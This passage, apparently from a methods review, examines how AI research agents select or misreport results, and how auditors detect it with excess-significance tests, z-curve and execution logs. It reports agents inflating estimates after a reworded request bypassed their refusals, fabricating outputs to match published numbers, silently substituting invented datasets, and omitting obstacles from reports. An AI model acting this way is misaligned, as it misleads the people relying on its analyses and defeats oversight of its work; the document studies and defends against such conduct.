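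An agent that makes many attempts per report inflates the power estimate further. On null data, the smallest p-value from 100 independent attempts has a median of about 0.007, which implies 77% power, although each attempt has only a 5% chance of significance. Five such reports, all significant, would usually pass the test, because the probability of five significant results at those estimated powers is about 0.26. Twenty would usually fail, because the probability drops to about 0.004. So the test can detect this kind of selection where p-curve can't, but it needs a fairly large batch of reports, and a larger one if the agent makes more attempts.

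The test can also mislead when the true effects differ between tasks. Suppose an honest agent works on 100 tasks with equal sample sizes. Twenty have a large effect that the planned test detects 99.9% of the time, and eighty have no effect. The agent should report about 24 significant results. But if an auditor calculates power from the average effect, each task appears to have 17% power, so E is only 17. The chance of 24 or more significant results then appears to be about 0.05, and the auditor would wrongly flag the agent. Other mixtures make E too high, which hides real selection. In a passage that Schimmack quotes, Ioannidis and Trikalinos call it "ill-advised" to apply their test while ignoring real differences between studies.

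An auditor can avoid averaging by estimating each study's power from its own result. But these estimates tend to be too low when the true power is above 50%, and Francis found that this causes many false alarms in large sets of studies with large effects. A version of the test that explicitly allows for true effects that vary between studies keeps false alarms rare, but in his simulations it seldom detected missing studies until a set contained more than ten reported results.

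### The dispute over single papers

Ioannidis and Trikalinos called their test exploratory. They thought it best suited to many meta-analyses at once, because most research questions have too few studies for it to work well. Francis applied it to individual psychology papers that reported several experiments. The probability that all the experiments in a paper succeed is the product of their powers. For four experiments at 50% power, that probability is 0.0625, which is below the 0.1 threshold.

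One of Francis's examples is a paper by Topolinski and Sparenberg, who reported that people who make or watch clockwise movements become more open to novelty. In one experiment, participants chose more unusual jellybeans from a tray that turned clockwise. The four studies had estimated powers of 0.526, 0.573, 0.514 and 0.503, so the probability that all four would succeed, as they did, was 0.078. Francis then simulated 10,000 fully reported sets of similar studies, and only 0.12% gave a lower probability. The true false-alarm rate was therefore far below the nominal 10%.

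Some of the researchers whose papers he flagged later disclosed missing results. Balcetis and Dunning revealed a sixth experiment that had narrowly missed significance, and Galak and Meyvis revealed five more experiments, some of them nonsignificant. Lakens (2016) recalls that he and his co-authors had left out a nonsignificant study and had run multiple comparisons without correcting for them. These admissions are weaker support for the test than they seem, because many papers that it never flagged probably have missing studies too. Lakens's case also shows why an auditor can't tell from a flag what went wrong. Leaving out a nonsignificant study widens the gap between O and E by lowering E, and uncorrected comparisons can widen it by raising O.

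Uri Simonsohn, one of p-curve's inventors, objected that a flag doesn't show how much is missing. If 100 experiments each have 97% power, the probability that all succeed is 0.97^100, or about 0.047, so the test flags the set when they do. Yet only about three failures are missing, and the effect is almost certainly real. Francis replied that nobody looking at such a set could know that only three were missing. The true effect might be slightly smaller than it looks, with 5 unreported failures, or about half as large, with 103. There might also be no effect, with 67 unreported failures and questionable methods that produced false positives 60% of the time. Francis gives a good reason to distrust the set, but he concedes that the test can't measure the bias.

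In *It Does Not Follow*, Simonsohn (2012) also accused Francis of cherry-picking by publishing critiques of the papers that failed his test. Francis acknowledged that nearly all his published critiques concerned papers that failed, but argued that each was a separate conclusion about a separate paper, which anyone could check. Simonsohn has the stronger argument about how many false alarms to expect among the published critiques, because that depends on how many papers Francis tested. The cherry-picking objection doesn't apply to Francis's later survey of 44 *Psychological Science* articles with four or more experiments, of which he flagged 82%.

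One of those articles was by van Boxtel and Koch (2016), who responded with *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*. Francis had combined all four of their experiments and calculated a probability of 0.071. They argued that the fourth was exploratory and didn't test their main claim. Without it, the probability was 0.19, and when they also dropped tests in the first experiment that they considered irrelevant, it was 0.35. They were defending their own work, but they found that similar choices about which tests to include could affect 34 of the 44 articles. The result of an excess-significance test therefore also depends on the analyst's choices. When they ran p-curve on the same 44 articles, they found evidence of p-hacking in only one.

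Richard Morey criticized the formula for E itself, arguing in *Statistical alchemy and the "test for excess significance"* (2015) that E depends on how researchers decide when to stop running studies. He demonstrated this in *The TES Challenge to Greg Francis* (2015) by simulating a million researchers who run studies with 50% power until one fails, then publish everything. By the formula, a set of five studies should contain 2.5 failures on average. Every set of five in the simulation contained exactly one, even though no results were hidden. Francis replied that the comparison includes only the sets that reached five studies and ignores the many that stopped earlier. Across all the simulated studies, half succeeded, as the formula predicts.

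Morey was right about a reader who comes across a single paper with five studies and doesn't know why there are five, while Francis was right about the full collection. In the comments, Morey suggested that the formula would hold if the number of studies didn't depend on their results, as in preregistered studies. A batch of agent tasks meets that condition if the auditor fixes its size in advance, but a user who keeps launching runs until one gives a disappointing result recreates Morey's simulation.

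Morey objects more broadly that bias is a property of the process that produces results, and no single sample can establish it or rule it out. *Should we buy what Greg Francis is selling?* (Etz, 2014) retells Morey's example of a person trying to write a random string of zeros and ones. People usually alternate too often, but even a biased person may write a string with exactly the right number of alternations. Similarly, a batch that passes the test may still come from an agent that reports selectively. *The consistency test may be too weak to be useful* (Vandekerckhove, Guan and Styrcula, 2013) concludes that when every paper in a literature is biased, removing the flagged papers from a meta-analysis leaves the estimated effects about as inflated as before. Francis countered that such filtering helps when only some of the papers are biased.

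### Z-curve

Z-curve estimates average power from the significant results alone, without assuming that all studies share one true effect. Brunner and Schimmack (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Population Mean Power Under Conditions of Heterogeneity and Selection for Significance*, and Bartoš and Schimmack (2022) extended it in *Z-curve 2.0*.

The analyst converts each significant p-value to a z-score, so that 0.05 becomes 1.96 and 0.001 becomes 3.29. Studies of a given power produce z-scores scattered around a fixed mean with a standard deviation of 1. Z-curve therefore fits a mixture of seven such distributions, with whole-number means from 0 to 6, and adjusts their weights until the part above 1.96 matches the data. The weights then give the *expected replication rate*, which is the average power of the significant studies, and the *expected discovery rate*, which is the average power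 of all the studies run, including unreported ones.

The average power of all studies can differ greatly from the average power of those with significant results. If half the studies have 80% power and half have 5%, the average across all of them is 42.5%, but the average among those with significant results is about 76%, because most of these come from the high-powered half. An auditor looking for excess significance needs to compare the 42.5% with the share of reported results that are significant. Estimating the average for all studies requires extrapolating to results that nobody has seen. A recent extension, *Z-Curve Plot* (2025), lets analysts check by eye whether a model of publication bias fits the z-scores, since even the best of several models may fit badly.

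Z-curve corrects for missing nonsignificant results but not for an agent that picks the best of many attempts, because this also changes the distribution of the significant z-scores. The best of 100 null attempts usually has a z-score of about 2.7, which z-curve would attribute largely to studies with real power. Also, 18 significant reports are very few for estimating seven weights.

### Tasks with a known effect

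An auditor testing an agent doesn't have to estimate power. The auditor can simulate datasets with an effect of chosen size, give each to a fresh run of the agent, and calculate the exact power of a planned test. Each task then adds its own known power to E, so inflated estimates and differences between true effects are no longer a problem. The auditor can also fix the number of tasks beforehand and keep every report, so that discarded runs can't explain an excess of significant results.

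The employment trial that Gunsilius and colleagues simulated allows a rough version of this check. With 78.8% power, the planned test should have succeeded on about 78 of the 99 datasets with a real effect, but GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result on all 99. If it had used that one test throughout, the probability of this would be 0.788^99, or about 6 in 100 billion. Power depends on the analysis as well as the effect, so the agent could have planned a more powerful test. But a single planned test would need at least 97% power to have even a 5% chance of succeeding on all 99 datasets. On null data, the choice of test doesn't affect the benchmark, because any valid planned test should give a significant result 5% of the time.

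An excess of significant results on such tasks could come from faulty statistics rather than selection. If the agent calculates standard errors that are too small, even an analysis it chose in advance will produce significant results too often. The auditor can check for this by running the agent's final code unchanged on new null datasets. If about 5% of those runs give false positives, the excess came from how the agent chose the analysis.

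Knowing the power also resolves Simonsohn's complaint about size. In the worked example, the agent's success rate was 90% against an expected 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 68% to 99%. This rate measures how the agent behaves with a certain prompt on a certain kind of task, and Morey said that bias is a property of that sort of process. Another prompt, or a real dataset with fewer outcomes to choose from, may produce a different rate.

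The count is much weaker evidence about any one of the 18 significant reports. Around ten would probably have been significant under the planned test, and around eight owe their significance to selection, but the total can't be used to tell which are which. Even some of the ten may describe a different analysis that came out better than the planned one. If the agent honestly ran one planned test on a dataset, its report still counts towards the excess like any other.

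## Controlled experiments on whether agents select what they report

An excess of significant results on tasks with known effects can show that an agent selects what it reports, but not why. Researchers have investigated the reasons by keeping the data and the question the same and changing only the instructions. If the reported result changes with the instructions, something other than the data is influencing it. How easily this happens varied between experiments. In one, agents refused to p-hack, while in another, models reported smaller effects just because the user wanted to show that there was no effect.

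### Open requests to p-hack

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, data from four published political-science papers with null or nearly null results. They described the research in two ways and put the agents under four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, which works out to ten for each combination of agent, paper, description and pressure level.

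*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that two agents' estimates were stable both under ordinary prompts and when the user explicitly asked for significant results. The agents refused direct requests to p-hack, which they called scientific misconduct. A reworded request got past the refusals, and both agents then searched systematically through specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater when the research design left more analytic choices open.

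The link with analytic choice is plausible but rests on only four papers. Because the data were real, the true effects are unknown, so the experiment measures how far the estimates moved, not how wrong they were. Ten sessions will reveal a large shift but can easily miss rare p-hacking. An agent that p-hacks in 10% of sessions has a 35% chance of not doing so in any of ten.

An agent may also recognise and refuse p-hacking when a user asks for it by name, yet still do it when the request sounds reasonable. The user in the employment trial never mentioned significance, and GPT-6-Luna still led with a false effect on nearly every null dataset. Users can't count on refusals in general, either. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of requests for academic fraud in which Grok-4 resisted some prompts at first, but in one case went on to supply invented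 benchmark results.

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey and opposite goals. They told Agent A to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and Agent B to find no correlation. Both agents had to use defensible methods, but could vary the sample, the weights, the control variables and how they constructed the outcome. Each got the result it was told to get. Agent A reported that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval for the reduction 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). Agent B reported no association (p = 0.855).

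The two results conflict less than their p-values suggest. In the same units, Agent B's estimate was +0.005 points, with an interval from −0.050 to +0.060. That interval contains Agent A's estimate and is about 2.4 times as wide as Agent A's own. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect the association, so its null result is not evidence against it. An agent seeking a null result can often get one by choosing an imprecise analysis, and tests for an excess of significant results will not detect this. Fa and Culjak present this as a toy demonstration, with one result per agent and no agent under neutral instructions, so it shows that such selection is possible but not how common it is.

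### A stated belief and an instruction to confirm it

A larger experiment examined agents' estimates and conclusions separately. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had agents investigate whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already analysed with the same survey data. They ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three prompts. Each run produced a written plan, code, estimates and a conclusion. The researchers classified each conclusion by hand as supporting the hypothesis or not.

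Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code estimated an average of 53 specifications per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a random sample of 20 human teams. In all three groups, most estimates were not significant. Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs, and Codex in 3.

In the second prompt, the researchers told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, a tiny change away from what that belief predicts. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams. The human comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of beliefs, because the teams' views were not randomly assigned.

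The agents' conclusions may have shifted a little. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. With only 20 runs per prompt, Claude Code's count would have had to reach 9 to be significant on Fisher's exact test, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect.

The third prompt instructed the agents to explore alternative defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. With this prompt, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs. Yet the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 19% to 26%, which is well within the uncertainty. Codex's supportive conclusions increased much less, from 3 to 5.

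Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of Claude Code's change to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six coefficients being negative and significant, compared with 8 under the confirmatory prompt. In three runs, the agent instead loosened its criterion. In one, it saw the results and then introduced a rule that counted 16 of 18 effects in the right direction as enough. In another, it favored a similar count over the nonsignificant test that its main specification called for.

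But missing rules can't be the whole explanation. Under the neutral prompt, both supportive conclusions came from runs without a rule, so none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis. Under the confirmatory prompt, only 12 runs lacked a rule, so at least 6 of the 18 supportive conclusions came from the 8 runs that had one. The agent loosened its criterion in only three runs, so in others it must have written an easier rule from the start or ignored its rule. It quite likely ignored its rule, because the number of conclusions that quoted one from the plan fell from 10 to 2. A written plan therefore gives limited protection unless someone compares it with the conclusion.

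All 120 runs used the same question and data. The agents could also search the web, so they might have found the original study's null result, which could have made them more cautious under the neutral prompt. The confirmatory prompt told the agents to select results, so the user would expect a selected result, but it could mislead a later reader who sees the conclusion without the prompt.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested a similar instruction on a task with right answers, reproducing the results of published papers. For some papers, the correct answer was that the agent could not complete the analysis. When the agents were pressed to match the published results, accuracy on those tasks fell from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. The agents went beyond selection to fabrication, filling the gaps with plausible but wrong output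 that drew on numbers from the paper itself. Overall accuracy did not reveal these failures because it stayed the same or rose, presumably because leaning towards the published number helps whenever that number is reproducible.

### Hints about the desired result

Users more often mention what they hope to find than order an agent to find it. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested such hints on simulated data about hospital mergers and prices. In one prompt, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the user wanted to show that they do or that they don't. Each prompt was given to 14 models that could run code, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each model ran each prompt 30 times on each of two datasets, or 15 times for Google's models, for a total of 2,160 responses.

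The simulated mergers raised prices by 7 to 10% in three hospital departments and had no effect in the other three. The increases were gradual, averaging about 4.2% across all six departments by the end of the period. A standard regression over the whole period gives 1.8%, because it includes months before the increases had taken full effect, and another accepted method gives 2.2%. An analyst who wants a larger or smaller estimate can therefore change it by a factor of two using defensible methods.

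The hints shifted the estimates of the best-performing models in the direction the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. The data contained a real increase, so the hint made their estimates less accurate. Allen and Peterson conclude that the models most accurate under the neutral prompt were often the ones most swayed by the hint. They suggest that a model that can see several ways to analyse the data and infer what the user wants has more opportunity to adjust its analysis to suit the user.

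The evidence that hints moved the leading models is stronger than the evidence for this trade-off. Allen and Peterson measured each model's shift by dividing the drop in its estimate by its estimate under the neutral prompt, then averaging over the six departments. In the three departments with no effect, an accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero, so dividing by it can make noise look like a huge shift. A change from 0.2% to −0.2% counts as a 200% drop, while a fall in a real effect from 8% to 4% counts as 50%. The measure could therefore penalise models for being accurate. Models that find little under the neutral prompt also have little room to drop. A separate score for methods and correct findings showed a similar pattern, but models that start with a high score also have more room to fall.

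The second dataset was the same data relabelled as shops and revenue, with the values multiplied by 100, so it shows that the result doesn't depend on the hospital topic but is not an independent dataset. Allen and Peterson also used GPT-5.2 to extract the findings and methods from each final response, and did not count the analyses the model ran to produce it. A model that ran ten regressions and reported the smallest effect would therefore look the same as one that chose a conservative method at the outset and ran it once. Both let the user's wishes affect the answer, but only the first chose what to report after seeing the results.

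### Misstated facts and slanted tone

An agent can also describe a result misleadingly without running more analyses. Balani and Panda tested this by giving a model four finished summaries of results and asking what each showed. The summaries described a real effect, an apparent effect that another variable explained, a null result from a large sample and a null result from a sample too small to settle the question. They combined each summary with each of four instructions and collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all. A second model, which knew the correct interpretation, judged whether each response got the facts wrong and whether its tone was slanted.

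| Results the model received | Neutral request | Request for honesty | Request for harsh criticism | Request to find significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0% | 0% | 97% | 3% |
| Effect explained by another variable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Null result, large sample | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| Null result, small sample | 3% | 13% | 70% | 100% |

The table gives the share of responses that misstated what the results showed. Under harsh criticism, the model dismissed a real effect, objecting to things like the sample size or the suspicious uniformity of the effects. The 100% is for the small study when the user wanted significance. There the model mostly declined to claim an effect, but it called the result a credible null, although the study could not distinguish a small effect from none. This error went against what the user wanted to hear. Across all 480 responses, the judge found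 only 5 that made a result look better than it was.

Tone changed much more often. The request to find significance slanted the tone of 90% of responses about the large null study, though none of them got the facts wrong. Harsh criticism slanted the tone of at least 83% of responses to every summary. A test that checks only the facts would miss these shifts in tone, and someone skimming an enthusiastic account of a null result may be misled.

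The judge did not fully separate factual errors from slanted tone, though. For the real effect under harsh criticism, it marked 97% of responses as factually wrong and 100% as slanted only in tone, even though a response slanted only in tone by definition reaches essentially the correct conclusion. Each row of the table also depends on a single summary, and 30 responses to the same text are weak evidence about other studies with the same kind of result. Balani and Panda do not name the model they tested.

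The model in this experiment had one set of numbers and could not get another, and it made hardly any false claims of an effect even when pushed strongly towards significance. Asher and colleagues' agents could run their own analyses and produce new estimates, which became inflated once a request got past the agents' refusals. The comparison suggests that much of the danger comes from having other results to choose from, though the two experiments differ in many other ways.

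### Selection that nobody asks for

Agents sometimes select what they report without being pressured to. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code a behavioural dataset on 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared all pairs of variables and reported the strongest result, that more educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). A search like this could easily produce such a result by chance. Nine variables are enough to make 36 pairs, and the smallest of 36 independent p-values from null data falls below 0.019 about half the time. The agent disclosed that it had searched all the pairs, but it still presented the result as statistically significant. This is a single anecdote, but the request was an ordinary one.

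When a person works with an agent, selection can go unreported in another way. Herdağdelen and colleagues (2026) studied 50 practitioners working with an agent that had been randomly assigned to lean towards one of two options. The practitioners followed that lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Because the lean was random, they can't have followed it so often just because the agent favoured the better option.

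In ordinary use, neither side would have a reason to report such an influence, because the agent only makes a suggestion and the practitioner will probably describe the decision as their own judgement. If an agent leans towards whichever analysis gave the clearest result and the practitioner approves it, the final report need not mention the agent. The experiment shows that a human in the loop is a weak safeguard against such a lean, but not that agents lean this way on their own, because the researchers set the lean.

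### Research agents outside statistics

Agents that do machine-learning research can select among training runs instead of p-values. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

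*Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites Owen's InnovationEval evaluation to show how selection can produce this kind of overstatement. The agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset. The agents themselves, not the software around them, did the selecting. They mentioned it only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained without the disallowed selection.

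Other reports are wrong for reasons unrelated to selection. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, and verification confirmed none of them. The agent's claims matched the verified results only after Chen built in checks that it had to pass. An agent that doesn't check its work will overstate its success even if it makes only one attempt, so an inflated report doesn't prove that the agent hid other attempts.

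Agents also leave out problems. OpenAI (2026) reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex made these omissions much rarer. The same models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, so better conduct does not guarantee fuller disclosure. Leaving out an obstacle misleads readers in a similar way to leaving out an unfavourable result, because the report describes a smoother process than the one that took place.

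The main counterevidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which followed agents through two machine learning research projects. The researchers read the raw model calls and all the code the agents committed, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion, although 7 of the 11 people they asked had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Some collaborators complained of the opposite fault, that an agent had settled on a negative result too early. Two projects can't establish that selective reporting is rare, but they show that long, open-ended work doesn't always lead to it.

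### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Models | Responses | What the researchers compared | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | 640 | Estimates | None until a reworded request, then inflation |
| Allen and Peterson | 14 models | 2,160 | The effect reported in the final answer | Leading models moved towards the desired result |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex | 120 | All estimates, and the final conclusion | Estimates barely moved, but Claude Code's conclusions did when told to confirm |
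| Balani and Panda | One model | 480 | Facts and tone | Facts moved in a few combinations, tone in most |

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in each run, and selective reporting does not change that average. An agent can fit the same 53 models under every prompt and change only which of them it emphasises. If every attempt is visible, selective reporting should therefore appear as stable estimates with a reversed conclusion. Allen and Peterson looked at the one effect that the model reported. Selection would show up directly in that effect, but so would a different choice of method, and they could not tell the two apart.

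The wording of the request explains some of the remaining differences, though stronger pressure doesn't always have a stronger effect. An explicit demand for significance did not sway Asher and colleagues' agents, while a mild "I want to show" swayed Allen and Peterson's best models. Agents may recognise the demand as misconduct and refuse, but treat a stated goal as part of an ordinary task. The belief in Alizadeh and colleagues' second prompt contained no request, which may be why it had so little effect. This explanation fits all three experiments, but none tested all these wordings on the same data. Asher and colleagues' data also had little effect to find, whereas the hospital data had a real effect that a model could play down.

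Those two experiments both appeared in February 2026, so differences between model generations are unlikely to explain why they disagree. Only Allen and Peterson compared older and newer models on the same task, and they found that the newer ones were more accurate but less stable. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came well before the GPT-6-Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 used in the employment trial.

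Neither company's agent performed consistently better. Claude Code followed the confirmatory prompt on the immigration question and Codex mostly did not, but both lost 30 percentage points of accuracy on the papers they could not reproduce. In one of Gunsilius and colleagues' tasks, Claude refused to pick the most compelling finding, and its choices did not depend noticeably on the results. In other tasks, agents chose an option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. A model that passes one test of selective reporting may therefore fail another that uses a different request or offers more analyses to choose from.

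Most of these measures also don't capture whether the agent disclosed what else it had tried. An agent that follows a confirmatory instruction and lists all 53 estimates does not mislead anyone who reads the list. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment with seven models on tasks that put the agent in a conflict, measures disclosure more directly. Two model judges decide whether the agent's report explains the conflict clearly, discloses it partly, omits it or misrepresents the work, and a label counts only if both choose it. The judges also read the agent's reasoning to check whether it considered the chance of an auditor noticing, or decided to leave the conflict out. A similar scale for data analysis would distinguish an agent that discloses its search from one that hides it, but only if the judges can see the agent's work as well as its report.

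## What reviewers see in the report and what the execution log adds

Peer reviewers usually judge a paper without seeing how the work was done. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes an AI conference whose reviewers accepted three of four papers by Carl, an AI system that worked with varying amounts of human help. The reviewers did not know that the author was a machine, and they could not have told from the papers alone how many experiments Carl had run and left out. But an agent's run can leave an *execution log*, a record of its commands, code and results. Luo and colleagues measured how much more an auditor finds with the log than without it. They first established what an auditor could find in the work of two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2.

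### A task with no answers to memorise

A language model may have been trained on the answers to any public benchmark, so Luo and colleagues invented a new task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts the row only if it meets several conditions, such as having exactly three triangles, a red symbol in fourth place and an even number of squares. The AI system has to design a program and train it on labelled examples to classify rows as accepted or rejected. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the difficulty and the errors in the labels, they knew what an honest result would look like.

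To find out whether the systems choose experiments by their test-set scores, the researchers ran 20 research projects with each system and took five candidate experiments from each project's log. The five candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then made a second version of each set in which they reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the worst training and validation scores now had the best test score. A system that chooses by validation score, as it should, would choose the same candidates in both versions. The researchers ran each system's selection step ten times on every set, giving 200 choices per system for each version.

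The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the best training and validation scores 82% of the time in the original sets and 31.5% of the time after the swap. It never chose the worst candidate in the original sets, but chose it 49% of the time after the swap gave that candidate the best test score. Agent Laboratory shifted less, with its choice of the best candidate falling from 78.5% to 43.5% and its choice of the worst rising from 1% to 10%, so it still relied mostly on training and validation scores.

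Only the test scores changed, so they must have caused the shift. The experiment does not measure how much this inflates a published result, but the inflation would be small here. With 10,000 test items and 80% accuracy, picking the best of five equally good candidates would raise the reported accuracy by at most about half a percentage point on average.

The tests for the other three failures found more carelessness than choices that made results look better. In one test, each system had to choose four benchmarks from a list of 20, which had meaningless names and ranged from easy to very hard. The only clue to a benchmark's difficulty was the supposed best accuracy achieved on it. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five groups when it saw these accuracies, compared with 18% when it didn't. Agent Laboratory chose the first four on the list about 80% of the time,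 whatever the order. Both systems chose before running any experiments, so they weren't selecting among their own results, but a preference for easy benchmarks also makes a method look better than it is.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether agents choose metrics misleadingly. They defined two equally reasonable accuracy scores, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. They then corrupted the labels so that one score came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, even when it was the less favourable one. When the colour score came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither score in 40% of its runs and used other measures instead.

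The last test was for data leakage, which means letting information from the test set into training. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect classifier could score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Neither system used them in its 20 runs. But The AI Scientist v2 replaced the dataset with a subsample or one it had made up in five runs, and it reported accuracies of 97 to 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory made a similar substitution in two runs and didn't mention it in either paper. It did explain in the log of one of those runs that it had made up the dataset to speed up training or prototyping.

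### An auditor with and without the log

Luo and colleagues then assembled 200 projects for each of the four faults, half with the fault and half without. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, audited each project twice, once with only the paper and once with the paper, logs and code. It was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For *post-hoc selection*, which means choosing what to report based on test results, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 70%.

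| Fault | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The log more than doubled the share of post-hoc selection that the auditor caught, but it did not reduce false alarms. Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four improvements, which is hard to reconcile with their accuracy figures. For post-hoc selection, the same test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.001 before any correction, which is still convincing evidence of an improvement but much weaker than the paper suggests.

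Other details of the experiment could have made detection look easier or harder than it is. Leakage and misleading metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by editing the code and logs, and planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But their published prompt for detecting post-hoc selection ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage, apparently a copying error. If the auditor received that wording, 70% may understate how well it would have done with the correct prompt. The auditor is also an old model by now, and a newer one might detect more from the same logs.

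Half the projects in this experiment had post-hoc selection, but the proportion among papers sent to a journal may be very different. Suppose a journal screens 1,000 AI-generated papers and 100 of them have this fault. With logs and code, the auditor would correctly flag 67 of the 100, but it would also flag 243 (27%) of the 900 sound papers. Only 22% of the 310 flagged papers would have the fault. With the papers alone, the auditor would flag 257, of which 12% would have the fault, barely more than the 10% expected from picking papers at random.

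If 500 of the 1,000 papers had the fault, 71% of the auditor's flags would be correct when it had logs and code. At the lower rate, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 27% to about 7% for most of its flags to be correct. Running more checks makes a false flag more likely. If errors on the four checks were independent, a paper with none of the faults would get at least one flag 77% of the time.

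An editor could therefore use these flags to decide which logs a person should read first, but not to reject papers. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper and actively audit them. Their results support requiring logs and code more strongly than they support having a model like this one do the audit.

### How a log audit proceeds

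An audit for selective reporting begins with a list of every attempt. The number of commands can differ from the number of attempts, because one command may fit dozens of models and another may crash before it produces anything. Suppose a log contains 30 commands meant to fit models. Four crash, three exactly repeat earlier analyses, and one is a loop that fits 12 models. The other 22 fit one new model each, so the agent made 34 attempts. The auditor also has to read the code, because the loop may print only the most significant of its 12 results, and the agent would then see only that one.

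Next, the auditor uses the order of events in the log to mark what the agent had seen when it chose its main result, including tables and charts as well as tests. An agent that looks at average earnings in each group and then runs one regression on earnings has made only one attempt, but it may have chosen that regression because of what it saw. This is the third of Gelman and Loken's four procedures, and counting tests would not reveal it. If the agent wrote a plan beforehand, the auditor can also compare the report with the plan.

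The third job is to match every number in the report to the output that produced it. A number with no source may be invented or left over from an earlier version of the analysis that the agent later changed. The auditor then goes back through the attempts, counts those the report leaves out, and notes how their results differ from the reported one.

Suppose the report in the example describes five attempts and gives 0.01 as the best p-value. A reader who assumes that these were independent and the only attempts would adjust it to 0.05. With 34 independent attempts, the adjusted value is 0.29. Overlap between the attempts would make the true figure lower, and Gunsilius and colleagues found that the count itself can vary a great deal from one sample to another. Even so, the reader now knows that the result is much weaker than it looked.

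*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that could take over some of this work. It copies the transcript of an agent's session and sorts it into a network of actions, files, checks and claims. Links show which action produced a file and which evidence supports a claim, so a reviewer can start from a claim in the final answer and trace it back to a table, then to the command that created the table. The paper demonstrates the software on two Codex sessions, one of them an analysis of air-quality data.

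To find omissions, an auditor would have to search the network in the opposite direction, starting from the results and looking for any with no link to a claim. A missing link doesn't prove an omission, because the software copies the basic records mechanically but a language model groups them and draws the links, and the model may have missed one. Kim and colleagues therefore tie every link to the original records so that a reviewer can check it.

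### Decisions that appear only in the code

Some omissions are visible without a log, because the final code contains choices that are missing from the write-up. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) present a method for finding these choices across a large collection of analyses. They tested it on the question of whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty-nine human teams had already studied this question and reported odds ratios from 0.89 (slightly lower odds) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). The collection combined 204 analyses by agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the work of 19 human teams whose code was available.

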